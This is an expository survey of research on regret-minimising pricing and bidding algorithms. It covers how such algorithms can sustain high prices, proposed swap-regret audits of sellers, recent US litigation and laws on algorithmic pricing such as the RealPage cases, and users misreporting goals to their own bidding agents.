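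The rival can reach its maximum by drawing its price at random from the distribution in the earlier schedule, so that its price is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$. The learner then earns the same from every price between 0.37 and 1. The rival can adjust its probabilities slightly to make the learner prefer a price just below 1. On average, each seller then earns about 0.37 and customers pay about 0.74.

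Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed almost the same values for lists of up to 200 prices. With prices in cents, every price from 36 to 98 cents was equally good for the learner, and the rival could get the learner to favour 98 by charging 99 slightly more often.

| Rival's pricing | Learner charges | Learner earns | Rival earns | Customers pay | Rival's external regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
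| No-swap-regret, like the learner | At most 0.02 | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 | At most 0.02 | 0 |
| Uniformly random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Best fixed mix | Just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Always 1 | Just under 1 | Nearly 1 | 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The first row assumes that prices are in cents and that the learner has no swap regret. In the other rows, prices are continuous and the learner can use any no-regret algorithm. The last row shows that the learner's algorithm alone guarantees customers nothing, since a rival that always charges the monopoly price lets the learner charge almost as much.

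Neither seller has a reason to give up the arrangement in the third row if each must choose one algorithm for the whole run and the learner's has no swap regret. The rival can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, and it already earns that by playing the best fixed mix. The learner can't do better against a fixed mix than to settle on a best response, which its algorithm does. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when each seller can choose any algorithm.

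In this equilibrium both sellers maximise their profit, and the rival's prices can't serve as a threat because they don't respond to anything the learner does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this to question the common view in economics that prices stay above the competitive level only if sellers threaten to punish one another for undercutting, or if one of them fails to maximise its profit. Hartline adds that nobody could distinguish the rival from a seller who charges high prices without knowing whether they are profitable.

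Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for a market in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers instead of losing them all to the cheaper one, provided that customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

### Larger markets

With more sellers, a single learner can help customers a lot. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers $N$ sellers whose AI agents keep the price at 1 with equilibrium strategies that may involve threats. One seller then replaces its agent with a person, whom the paper models as a no-regret learner.

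The bound on what customers pay explains why the price falls. Since the original strategies were in equilibrium, the seller can't gain by switching. If it was the least profitable of the $N$ sellers, it earned at most $1/N$ before, so it earns at most $1/N$ afterwards. Putting $u=1/N$ into the formula gives an average price of at most

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

Collina and colleagues prove a bound of this order for any seller whose profit was no higher than the median. Such a seller earned at most $2/N$, so the limit is the one the formula gives for half as many sellers. With ten sellers, the limit is 0.33 if the least profitable one switches and 0.52 if a median one does.

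They also construct an equilibrium that reaches the bound. Every seller charges 1, and if one undercuts, a designated competitor starts choosing its prices at random, charging at least $p$ with probability $1/(Np)$. The undercutting seller then earns about $1/N$ whatever it charges, so it has no reason to start. A no-regret learner does undercut, and a small adjustment to the competitor's probabilities leads the learner to settle just below 1. Customers then pay the competitor's random price, which averages $(1+\ln N)/N$.

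If $M$ sellers have no regret, the price falls much faster. Let $W$ be the average price customers pay. The sellers' payoffs add up to $W$, so at least one of the $M$ learners earns no more than $W/M$. The formula then gives

$$W\;\le\;\frac{W}{M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{W}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad W\;\le\;\frac{M}{e^{M-1}}.$$

| Number | Limit if the least profitable of this many sellers switches | Limit if this many sellers have no regret |
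|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

The last column is an outcome guarantee for customers. It holds whatever the other sellers do, even if they are colluding, careless or trying to manipulate the learners. With five no-regret sellers, customers pay at most 9% of the monopoly price on average, however many other sellers there are. With only one, customers have no guarantee, because the formula gives 1 when $M=1$, which is the full monopoly price.

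Collina and colleagues identify two cases in which one seller's switch does not help. In the first, the seller that switches was already taking most of the profit. For example, the other sellers may all charge 1 and threaten one another with a price war, while letting one favoured seller charge slightly less and make every sale. If that seller becomes a no-regret learner, it will keep charging slightly less than 1.

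The other exception is a group of rivals that adapts to the switch. The bound for a single learner assumes that the rivals respond to undercutting as they had planned. If they can agree on new strategies once they know who has switched, they can treat the learner as the favoured seller and keep the price close to 1, no matter how many of them there are. They give up sales to the learner, but each may still prefer this to a price war that would leave everyone with nothing. Adapting does not help them against several no-regret sellers, because the bound for $M$ learners holds for every strategy the others might use.

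Experiments with people broadly fit this pattern. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory studies by Normann and Sternberg and by Werner in which prices rose as more sellers adopted pricing algorithms. In another study, Schauer and Schnurr found that markets with both people and algorithms could have lower prices than markets with only people, because the two had trouble coordinating.

### Q-learning

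Much of the concern about pricing algorithms comes from simulations that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, including its effect on later profits. Q-learning does not guarantee low regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that these sellers learned to cut their prices when a competitor did, then slowly raise them again. This punished undercutting and kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed the sellers to do so.

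Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, doubt that many firms set prices with Q-learning. Training takes long and is costly, and the simulated collusion depended on careful choices about the algorithm's memory, the weight it gives to future profit and how often it experiments. They study a simpler method that they consider more common.

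### Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices

In the model of Baek and colleagues, each seller records its own prices and sales, fits a straight line to them, and charges the price that is most profitable according to that line. It ignores its rivals' prices. The products differ, so a more expensive seller still has customers.

Suppose two sellers each sell $1-p+\tfrac12 q$ units, where $p$ is the seller's own price and $q$ is its rival's. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is $2/3$, and the monopoly price is 1. If the two prices have always moved together, then $q=p$ in every record. Each seller sees sales of $1-\tfrac12 p$, so customers appear half as sensitive to price as they really are. The price that maximises $p(1-\tfrac12 p)$ is 1, so both sellers charge the monopoly price without any threat or agreement.

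The sellers' prices need not be related at the start. Baek and colleagues let each seller first try independent random prices for a while and then use its fitted line to set its price. If both prices start too low, each seller's line implies a higher price, and the two prices rise together. Each seller then sells more than it expected, so it raises its price again.

They prove that if the sellers' initial prices are similar enough and all on the same side of the competitive price, prices end up above the competitive level. When the sellers all start around the same price, experiment very little at first and then follow their fitted lines for a long time, the result depends on that starting price:

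- If it is between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices stay where they started.
- If it is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, prices end at the monopoly level.

Customers who get unusually low prices at first may therefore end up paying the most. The outcome also depends on chance. When both sellers started at 0.66, just below the competitive price, about a quarter of 2,500 simulated runs stayed near the competitive price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

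A no-regret requirement would rule out this particular outcome. When both sellers charge 1, each sells half a unit and earns 0.50. A seller who charged 0.75 instead would sell 0.75 units and earn 0.5625, so each has regret of 0.0625 per round. The sellers don't discover this because their fitted lines show no benefit from a lower price and they stop experimenting after the initial period.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study what happens when sellers keep experimenting. In one of their examples, the competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. When both sellers gradually reduced the size of their experiments, one of three 10,000-round runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, another near the monopoly price, and the third near neither.

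When both sellers keep experimenting by a steady amount, prices converge to the competitive level. Each seller's random price changes are independent of its rival's, so its records eventually show how customers respond when it alone changes its price. Wu and Zeevi prove convergence when the experimentation is strong enough. They also simulated 18 markets with far weaker experimentation than the proof requires, and the sellers' pricing errors died out in all of them.

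Steady experimentation costs the sellers money, because most of their prices are slightly wrong. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model avoids this cost, because it can learn the true demand while experimenting less and less. It also earns more than sellers who ignore their rivals. Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers will choose to take their rivals' prices into account, and that prices will then be competitive. They regard high prices among sellers who ignore one another as a failure to learn rather than collusion.

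That gives customers some protection, but only if sellers notice that they could earn more with a better model. When both settle near the monopoly price, each earns more than it would under competition and may see no reason to change its model. In the example from Baek and colleagues, a seller earns 0.50 at the monopoly price and 0.44 at the competitive price.

### Evidence from real markets

Baek and colleagues also ran their pricing method on a model of apartment rentals in the Boston area. The model used census data on 801 rentals and 920 households, and treated each rental as a separate firm. Its demand model came from Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier research on the US rental market. A monopolist who owned every apartment would charge about 25% more than the rents in the data.

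Each simulated landlord experimented for 50 periods and then followed its fitted demand curve for 450. The average starting rent varied between 80% and 130% of the actual level. The median rent finished above the actual level across most of this range, and the increase was smallest when landlords started near actual rents. When landlords started 20% below the actual level and experimented for only ten periods, nearly all rents were well above it after just five more periods.

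The simulation suggests that the effect can persist in a market with hundreds of different products and a realistic demand curve. It is not evidence that algorithms have raised rents in Boston, because Baek and colleagues chose the landlords' costs so that actual rents would be the competitive ones. The model therefore could not have detected an increase that had already happened.

Wu and Zeevi call the direct evidence sparse. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), looks at petrol stations in Germany. Collina and colleagues cite it among several that link pricing algorithms to higher prices in real markets. Such studies can show that customers pay more where sellers use algorithms, but not whether the sellers had regret. Calculating a station's regret would require estimating how much petrol it would have sold at prices it never charged.

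## Auditing sellers for low regret

If a seller sometimes varies its price at random, its own records show how much it would have sold at other prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a legal test based on these records. A seller would count as competitive if its swap regret goes to zero, and every seller would have to demonstrate this from its data.

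### The case for swap regret

Any seller can meet this standard by running a no-swap-regret algorithm, whatever its rivals do. The standard also allows prices to rise together for ordinary reasons. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then, and this is not collusion. Swap regret allows for this because it is calculated separately for each price, using only the days when the seller charged that price.

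A test based on records also avoids the problems of examining software. Hartline and colleagues argue that reading source code is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Running the program in a simulated market could miss behaviour that appears only in real use, and a firm could hide such behaviour from the regulator, as Volkswagen did in its emissions tests.

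The proposal goes further than American antitrust law, which generally requires evidence of an agreement. A seller may lawfully keep its price high because it expects its rival to match any cut. The audit would count this as regret, because regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The audit would in effect require this, and Hartline and colleagues defend it by arguing that sellers can easily find algorithms that comply.

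### From sales records to a verdict

In each round, the seller records the probability with which its algorithm chose each price, the price it drew and what it sold. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at every price. If the seller had a 10% chance of charging \$2, did so and made a sale, count ten sales at \$2 for that round. Count zero for every price it did not charge.
2. For each price the seller charged, find the substitute that would have earned the most, and add up the gains.
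3. Repeat the second step for every unit cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for error and compare the result with a threshold.

The counts in the first step are badly wrong in any single round but correct on average. If a price of \$2 would have made a sale, the test counts ten sales one time in ten and none otherwise, which averages to one.

The third step gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs. In the six-day example at the start, the shop charged \$2 on days 4 to 6 and made one sale, when a price of \$1 would have made three. If each unit costs the shop $c$, switching to \$1 would have gained

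$$3(1-c)-(2-c)=1-2c.$$

The shop actually has no costs, so its swap regret is one dollar. But if the regulator can't rule out a cost of 50 cents, the test finds no regret. The calculation is quick even for a continuous range of costs, because the gain from each substitution is linear in $c$.

Finally, the regulator chooses a tolerated level of regret $r$ and passes the seller if its estimated regret plus the margin is at most $2r$. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ will very probably pass. A seller whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The margin grows if the seller experiments too little, so a competitive seller with poor records also fails.

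### How much data the test needs

Suppose there are $k$ possible prices, the highest is $\bar p$, and the seller charges each with probability at least $m$ in every round. For a chance of error of at most $\alpha$, Hartline and colleagues give the number of rounds as

$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac1m+1\right)^{2}.$$

Suppose a shop has ten prices up to \$10, the tolerated regret is 50 cents per round and the chance of error is 5%. The shop can make its algorithm auditable by choosing a price uniformly at random in 2.5% of rounds, so that $m$ is 0.25%. The formula gives about 107 billion rounds, which would take about 200,000 years for a shop that repriced every minute and over three years for a platform that made a thousand sales a second.

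More experimentation would reduce the data needed but increase regret. If the shop charged a random price in 20% of rounds, it would need only 1.7 billion rounds. But those random prices could cost it up to \$2 per round on average, four times the tolerated regret.

A seller with an excellent record can't pass much sooner, because the margin for error uses the same bound. Even with an estimated regret of zero, the shop would need a quarter of the data in the formula. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the data requirement is large, recommends the method for online markets with very frequent sales, and leaves finding a better bound as an open problem.

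### Prices the seller never charges

The refined test no longer requires a seller to try every price. For a price the seller had no chance of charging, the test uses the highest sales that fit the record. For example, a shop might always prefer \$2.99 to \$3.00. Customers buy no more at a higher price, so sales at \$3.00 can't exceed sales at \$2.99, and the shop's apparent gain from switching is at most a cent per round.

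A shop that charged only \$2.99 would still fail, because the test would assume that it could have made the same sales at \$10. That would make \$2.99 look like a serious mistake. The shop has to try a few higher prices to show that raising the price loses customers. For prices below the lowest one it tried, the test assumes that every customer would buy.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* calls the result "pessimistic" regret. It proves that no test can pass more sellers than this one and still reliably catch those with lasting regret. The data formula stays the same, except that $m$ is now the smallest probability among the prices the seller uses. If the shop in the example gave every price it used a probability of at least 10%, it would need 80 million rounds, or about 150 years of repricing every minute.

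Some sellers may not have recorded their probabilities. If a seller's algorithm changes slowly, the regulator can estimate the probabilities from how often each price appears over a short period.

### A run and the algorithm behind it

Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one. The seller passes the audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts this result even if the regulator has evidence of the coin toss, because the test applies to what happened in one run and not to the algorithm that produced it.

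The paper also proves that no test of the records can determine the seller's expected regret before the toss. That regret lies between the regrets of the two programs, but the records look exactly as if the seller had only ever had the program it used, so no amount of data from that run shows what the other would have done.

An audit therefore examines only one outcome from the algorithm's menu, and a program could pass audits until it faced a rival that led it to raise its prices.

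### Why external regret is too weak

An audit for external regret would miss some sellers who have private information. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, A and B, whose unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each customer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither value exceeds its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B.

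Suppose A can recognise customers who value both products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while B always charges 0.66. A earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn from its best single price, so it has no external regret. It does have swap regret, because charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would earn it another 0.013 per round. But B has some external regret, so an audit of both sellers could still find a problem.

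*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* constructs a market where neither seller has private information or shows external regret. One seller is an optimizer and the other is a mean-based learner. Both have zero costs, and a customer buys one unit per round. Each cell of the payoff table gives the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner charges 1 | Learner charges 2 | Learner charges 3 |
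|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer charges 1** | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| **Optimizer charges 2** | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| **Optimizer charges 3** | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In the best equilibrium for the sellers, both charge 2. The optimizer instead charges 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds. During the first phase the learner also charges 1, because a price of 3 would earn it very slightly less than the table shows.

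When the optimizer raises its price, a price of 3 soon has the highest past total for the learner. A price of 2 would now earn the learner more per round, but its total starts 85 points behind and catches up by only 0.075 points a round. It would need 1,133 rounds to take the lead, and the run ends after 1,100.

| | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always charge 2 | 2,583 | 1,617 | 4,200 |
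| Steered run | 2,644.5 | 1,655.5 | 4,300 |

Each seller would have earned the same amount by always charging 3, so neither has external regret. But both have swap regret, because the optimizer would have earned 155 more by charging 2 during the first phase, and the learner would have earned 82.5 more by charging 2 during the second.

Over the whole run, customers pay about 2% more than in the equilibrium, because the low prices in the first phase nearly make up for the high prices in the second. Customers who arrive in the second phase pay 50% more.

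### High prices that pass and low prices that fail

An audit for swap regret can still pass sellers who charge too much if the regulator does not know their costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* again simulates the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, this time without private information. Both sellers use a simple form of Q-learning that does not remember past prices. After a million rounds, most of the 100 runs had settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55.

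The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. The estimate is lower at 0.3 because a price of 0.60 is the best reply to a rival's price of 0.65 for a seller whose cost is about 0.26, which is close to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator had to allow for a cost of 0.3.

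The seller need not have lied to anyone, since its algorithm had the correct cost from the start. The paper's remedy is for the regulator to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to log the costs their clients enter.

The same problem arises in Baek and colleagues' model, where sellers ignore their rivals' prices and can end up charging the monopoly price of 1. The sellers have no costs, but 1 would be the competitive price if each unit cost them 0.50. They would therefore pass the audit if the regulator could not rule out that cost.

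Knowing the sellers' costs does not help an auditor if a high price is itself an equilibrium. In the pricing game from Crippa and colleagues, for example, two sellers who always charge 4 would pass the audit.

The audit can also fail a seller whose prices are good for customers, because regret counts profit missed by pricing too low as well as too high. In the simulated market, suppose the first seller charged 0.30 while its rival charged 0.55. Its regret would be at least 0.02 at any cost from zero to 0.3, so it would fail under the threshold that the Q-learning seller passed while charging 0.60. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that failing sellers who do not maximise profit is a minor problem, because they have no good business reason to price that way. It may be a bigger problem for customers, who benefit from the low prices.

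### Rivals the audit does not reach

A seller can honestly pass the audit while its customers pay high prices. The learner facing a rival that prices at random would do so. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that the rival would fail its own audit, and it certainly would, because its regret is 3/8 of the monopoly price per round. The regulator would not have to prove the rival's intent, since Hartline also counts overpricing out of ignorance as uncompetitive.

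This reply works only if the regulator can audit the rival. If the rival is a foreign firm, or a small one with too few sales to provide the data an audit needs, customers gain no protection from the learner passing its own audit. Auditing any two sellers is enough if all the goods are identical and sellers have no costs, but there is no such result for sellers of different products, because each audited seller would best-respond to the others' high prices.

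Chassang and Ortner (2023) suggest regulating the software directly. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, each seller would have to attach a monitoring program, called a pricing wrapper, to its pricing software so that the two together satisfy a no-regret property. Unlike an audit of past records, a wrapper that ensured this against every opponent would also cover situations that have not arisen yet, and customers would not have to wait for billions of rounds of data.

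But the regulator would have to make sure sellers used the wrapper. It would also have to choose the right kind of regret, since a wrapper that controlled only external regret would let the optimizer in the example above steer the learner. And like an audit, a wrapper on one seller does not restrain its rivals.

The wrapper idea developed from a method by Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) for detecting collusion in procurement auctions. Their method allows a firm's costs to change from round to round, but it requires every firm's bids and checks only proportional changes to a firm's own bids. The 2024 audit uses one seller's records and checks any substitution of prices, but it assumes a fixed cost.

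### The law in December 2026

The largest American dispute over pricing algorithms concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' current non-public data to set rents. It may still train its models on such data that is at least a year old.

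Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly \$360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly \$360M to renters*). Some landlords have also settled with the authorities. Willow Bridge reached a deal with the Department of Justice (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and LivCor agreed to pay \$7 million in penalties in a settlement with nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts \$7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

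RealPage argues that its federal settlement makes the states' pending antitrust claims moot, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and several landlords, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

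California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law covers algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits firms from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. New York's law applies only to housing and prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among landlords. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in January 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data.

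| Measure | What it restricts | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Federal settlement with RealPage | Use of competitors' current non-public data | Inputs |
| California's 2025 law | Agreements and coercion that involve a shared algorithm | Communication |
| New York's 2025 law | Software that coordinates rents | Algorithms |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (proposed) | Use of competitors' non-public data | Inputs |
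| Pricing wrapper (proposed) | How a seller's software learns | Algorithms |
| Swap-regret audit (proposed) | Prices that a seller could profitably have replaced | Prices |

None of these measures sets a maximum price. The restrictions on inputs and communication suit a case like RealPage's, where the alleged harm came from pooling confidential data. The sellers in Baek and colleagues' model share no data, so these restrictions would not affect them. They also would not affect a rival that picks its prices at random, since it needs no data.

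### Information that learning creates

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that some of these measures go too far. They interpret the two state laws, the Senate bill and the Justice Department's case as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. Their main theorem shows that learning can create valuable information even when nobody shares data.

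In a correlated equilibrium, a player's recommended action may reveal something about what the others will do. This information has value if following the recommendations earns the player more than any fixed action would. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for ties, each player averages 0 by following a mediator who avoids ties and would average −2 with any fixed action, so the information is worth 2 per round.

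A correlated equilibrium is information-value-free if every player has some fixed action that would earn it as much as following the recommendations. Equivalently, no player has swap regret or negative external regret. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, because the players randomise independently. Given the whole game, a computer can quickly find such an equilibrium by solving one linear program for each pair of fixed actions.

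Hartline and colleagues prove that ordinary learning algorithms can't be relied on to reach one. Their proof starts from an example in which the learner's payoffs are almost the same as in the game with Left, Mid and Right:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **Down** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. Ignoring small errors, a learner with no swap regret behaves as follows:

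- In the first half it plays Left and earns 250. If it played anything else, the opponent could keep playing Up and leave it with regret.
- In the second half it plays Left at most 250 times. After that, Left would have lost money overall, and the learner would have done better to replace it with Right.
- It does not play Right in the second half, because Mid would have earned more in those rounds. It therefore plays Mid at least 250 times.

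The learner earns at least 250 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more than 0. Its external regret is therefore at most −0.25 per round. The learner's switch from Left to Mid carries information about the opponent's switch from Up to Down, and the learner gains by using that information. In the full proof, a second learner replaces this scripted opponent.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, each learner sees what all its actions would have earned, which a real seller usually does not. Second, the second learner must be "smooth", meaning that it shifts gradually between two actions when their payoffs are close enough. Exponential weights and gradient ascent are both smooth, but algorithms that guess an equilibrium and jump to it are not. Finally, the proof uses games designed to be difficult, with a different game for each run length.

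Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that these games may not be typical, but argue that a blanket ban on implicit information would still interfere with learning in markets where learning leads to competitive prices. The theorem does not show that pricing software must create valuable information in any particular market. They cite earlier work in which common algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in some first-price auctions and models of price competition, so the information has no value there in the long run.

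The theorem is also compatible with keeping competitors' confidential data out of shared software, because the learners in the proof learn only from their own payoffs. Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny of shared software vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. They would pair this with legal protection for sellers whose algorithms pass a statistical audit.

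## Users who choose the algorithm or misstate its goal

A rule that software must have no regret still lets the user choose which permitted algorithm to run and what payoff to tell it to maximise. For example, an advertiser may type the value of a click into a website and leave the bidding to a program. The regret guarantee then applies to the value the advertiser typed, whether or not it is true.

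Users can benefit from giving their own software a false goal, because it can make their program act in ways that change how other users' programs react. Regret calculations leave out these reactions because they hold everyone else's actions fixed.

### Misstating a value in an auction

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each report a value to a bidding agent, which then bids in a long series of auctions for identical items. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. People who bid for themselves in such an auction can never do better than bidding their true value.

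Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to Erin and 0.5 to Finn, and both use exponential weights. If both report their true values, Erin's agent almost always loses and she earns nothing. If Erin reports a value of 1 instead, her agent soon learns to bid above 0.5, because such a bid always wins. Finn's agent then loses no matter what it bids. Every bid earns zero, so the bids' total earnings stop changing, and the agent keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. Erin wins at an average price of about 0.27 and earns 0.13 per auction.

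Erin's agent has no regret for a value of 1, but it has some for her true value of 0.4, because it sometimes pays more than that. If Finn's bids were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, she would earn 0.15 per auction, whereas a fixed bid of 0.4 would have earned 0.16. Finn's agent also has no regret, since it could only have won by paying more than 0.5. Requiring no swap regret would not help, because each agent already plays a best response for its reported value in every round.

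The auctioneer receives 0.27, compared with 0.4 if both users had bid their true values themselves. The item also goes to the user who values it less. Finn could retaliate at no cost by reporting 0.9, which would raise Erin's average price above her value. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria between the users. In each, one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports anything up to a little under twice the first user's true value. The auctioneer gets roughly half of the lower report, so its revenue could be almost anything from zero to the first user's true value.

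False reports can also mislead researchers. Hartline describes a method that infers bidders' values by assuming they have low regret. The values that best fit the bids of Erin's agent are 0.5 and above, which excludes her true value.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the user with the higher reported value wins and pays about the lower reported value. Each user therefore does best by reporting truthfully. Erin could still win by reporting 1, but she would pay 0.5 for an item worth 0.4 to her. Truthful reporting is also best with agents that have no swap regret, but not necessarily with agents that merely have no external regret.

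Users no longer benefit from reporting honestly when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots. In one example, the top slot brings one click, the other brings half a click, and each user values a click at 1.

| Reports | First user earns | Second user earns | Auctioneer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| As high as possible, and 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

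The second row is an equilibrium between the users, and it cuts the auctioneer's share of the total from 31% to 11%. Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. These figures rely on a bidding pattern that Kolumbus and Nisan observed in simulations but have not proved.

The auctioneer can repair the second-price auction by changing its rules. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the runner-up's agent learns to bid its full value if it learns faster than the winner's agent, and never does otherwise. A small amount of randomness in who wins removes this dependence, because even a low-bidding agent then wins occasionally and keeps learning. Both agents come to bid the values their users reported, so users again do best by reporting their true values.

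### Misstating a cost in a market

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) applies the same idea to two firms that choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 0.50 to make. Each firm reports a cost to its agent, and if both agents use no-regret algorithms, their average outputs settle at the equilibrium for the reported costs.

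If one firm reports 3/8 instead of 1/2, its agent produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. The firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. When both firms misreport, they end up reporting 0.40, and both earn less than if they had been honest. Customers gain because output rises and the price falls. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in markets of this type, with two firms and constant unit costs, misreporting never raises the price. Even when a low-cost firm drives its rival out, it produces more alone than the two would have produced together.

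The effect reverses when firms compete on price, because a seller's best response to a higher price is usually to raise its own. In the earlier market, each seller sells $1-p+\tfrac12 q$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ its rival's, and neither has costs. If their no-regret agents' prices differ from the equilibrium for the reported costs by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the agents' regrets add up to at least the average of $d_1^2+d_2^2-d_1d_2$, which is positive unless both differences are zero. The agents must therefore settle at that equilibrium, and each seller can work out which cost to report.

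| Firms choose | True cost | Reported cost | Honest price | Actual price | Honest profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Prices | 0 | 0.091 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.444 | 0.463 |

In the second row, the sellers pretend to have costs, and customers pay 9% more. So the same learning guarantee and freedom to misreport help customers in one market and hurt them in the other.

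Misreporting can affect third parties even when it leaves the users' own payoffs unchanged. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example based on matching pennies, in which each user can gain by lying if the other is honest. When both lie optimally, they earn the same as if both had told the truth. But one of the four outcomes, in which the players choose "top" and "left", occurs in 13% of rounds instead of 27%, which would affect a third party who depends on that outcome.

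### Which algorithm to run

Users who report their true payoffs still have to choose an algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms by what the learner earns when an optimizer best-responds to them. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it against every possible optimizer, and more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other dominates it. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but exponential weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader are dominated in some games.

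This follows from the algorithms' menus. All no-regret menus have the same lowest payoff for the learner, but some contain more outcomes at that payoff than others. These extra outcomes can only hurt the learner, because an optimizer who likes one will choose it over something that may be better for the learner. The no-swap-regret menu contains as few of them as a no-regret menu can. Extra outcomes that give the learner more than the minimum may help, since they can tempt an optimizer away from worse ones, so many other algorithms are Pareto-optimal too.

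A user thus has a good reason to adopt a no-swap-regret algorithm, because no alternative is better against every counterpart. This doesn't help outsiders, since the comparison uses only the learner's payoff. Suppose the learner in the Up/Down game earned 1.01 instead of 1 by playing Left against Up. Always playing Left, which never harms the third party, would then be Pareto-optimal, even though it has high regret against Down. Every no-swap-regret algorithm would also be Pareto-optimal, but with these the third party loses 10 a round when the optimizer prefers Down.

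Whether a no-swap-regret learner or one that always plays Left is better for the user depends on the optimizer. The original optimizer always plays Down, so a no-swap-regret learner earns 1 and a learner that always plays Left earns nothing. But suppose the optimizer earns 1 from Up against Left, 3 from Up against Right, and nothing from Down. If the learner always plays Left, this optimizer plays Up and the learner earns 1.01. If the learner has no swap regret, the optimizer plays Down just over half the time to keep the learner on Right, and the learner earns only about 0.5.

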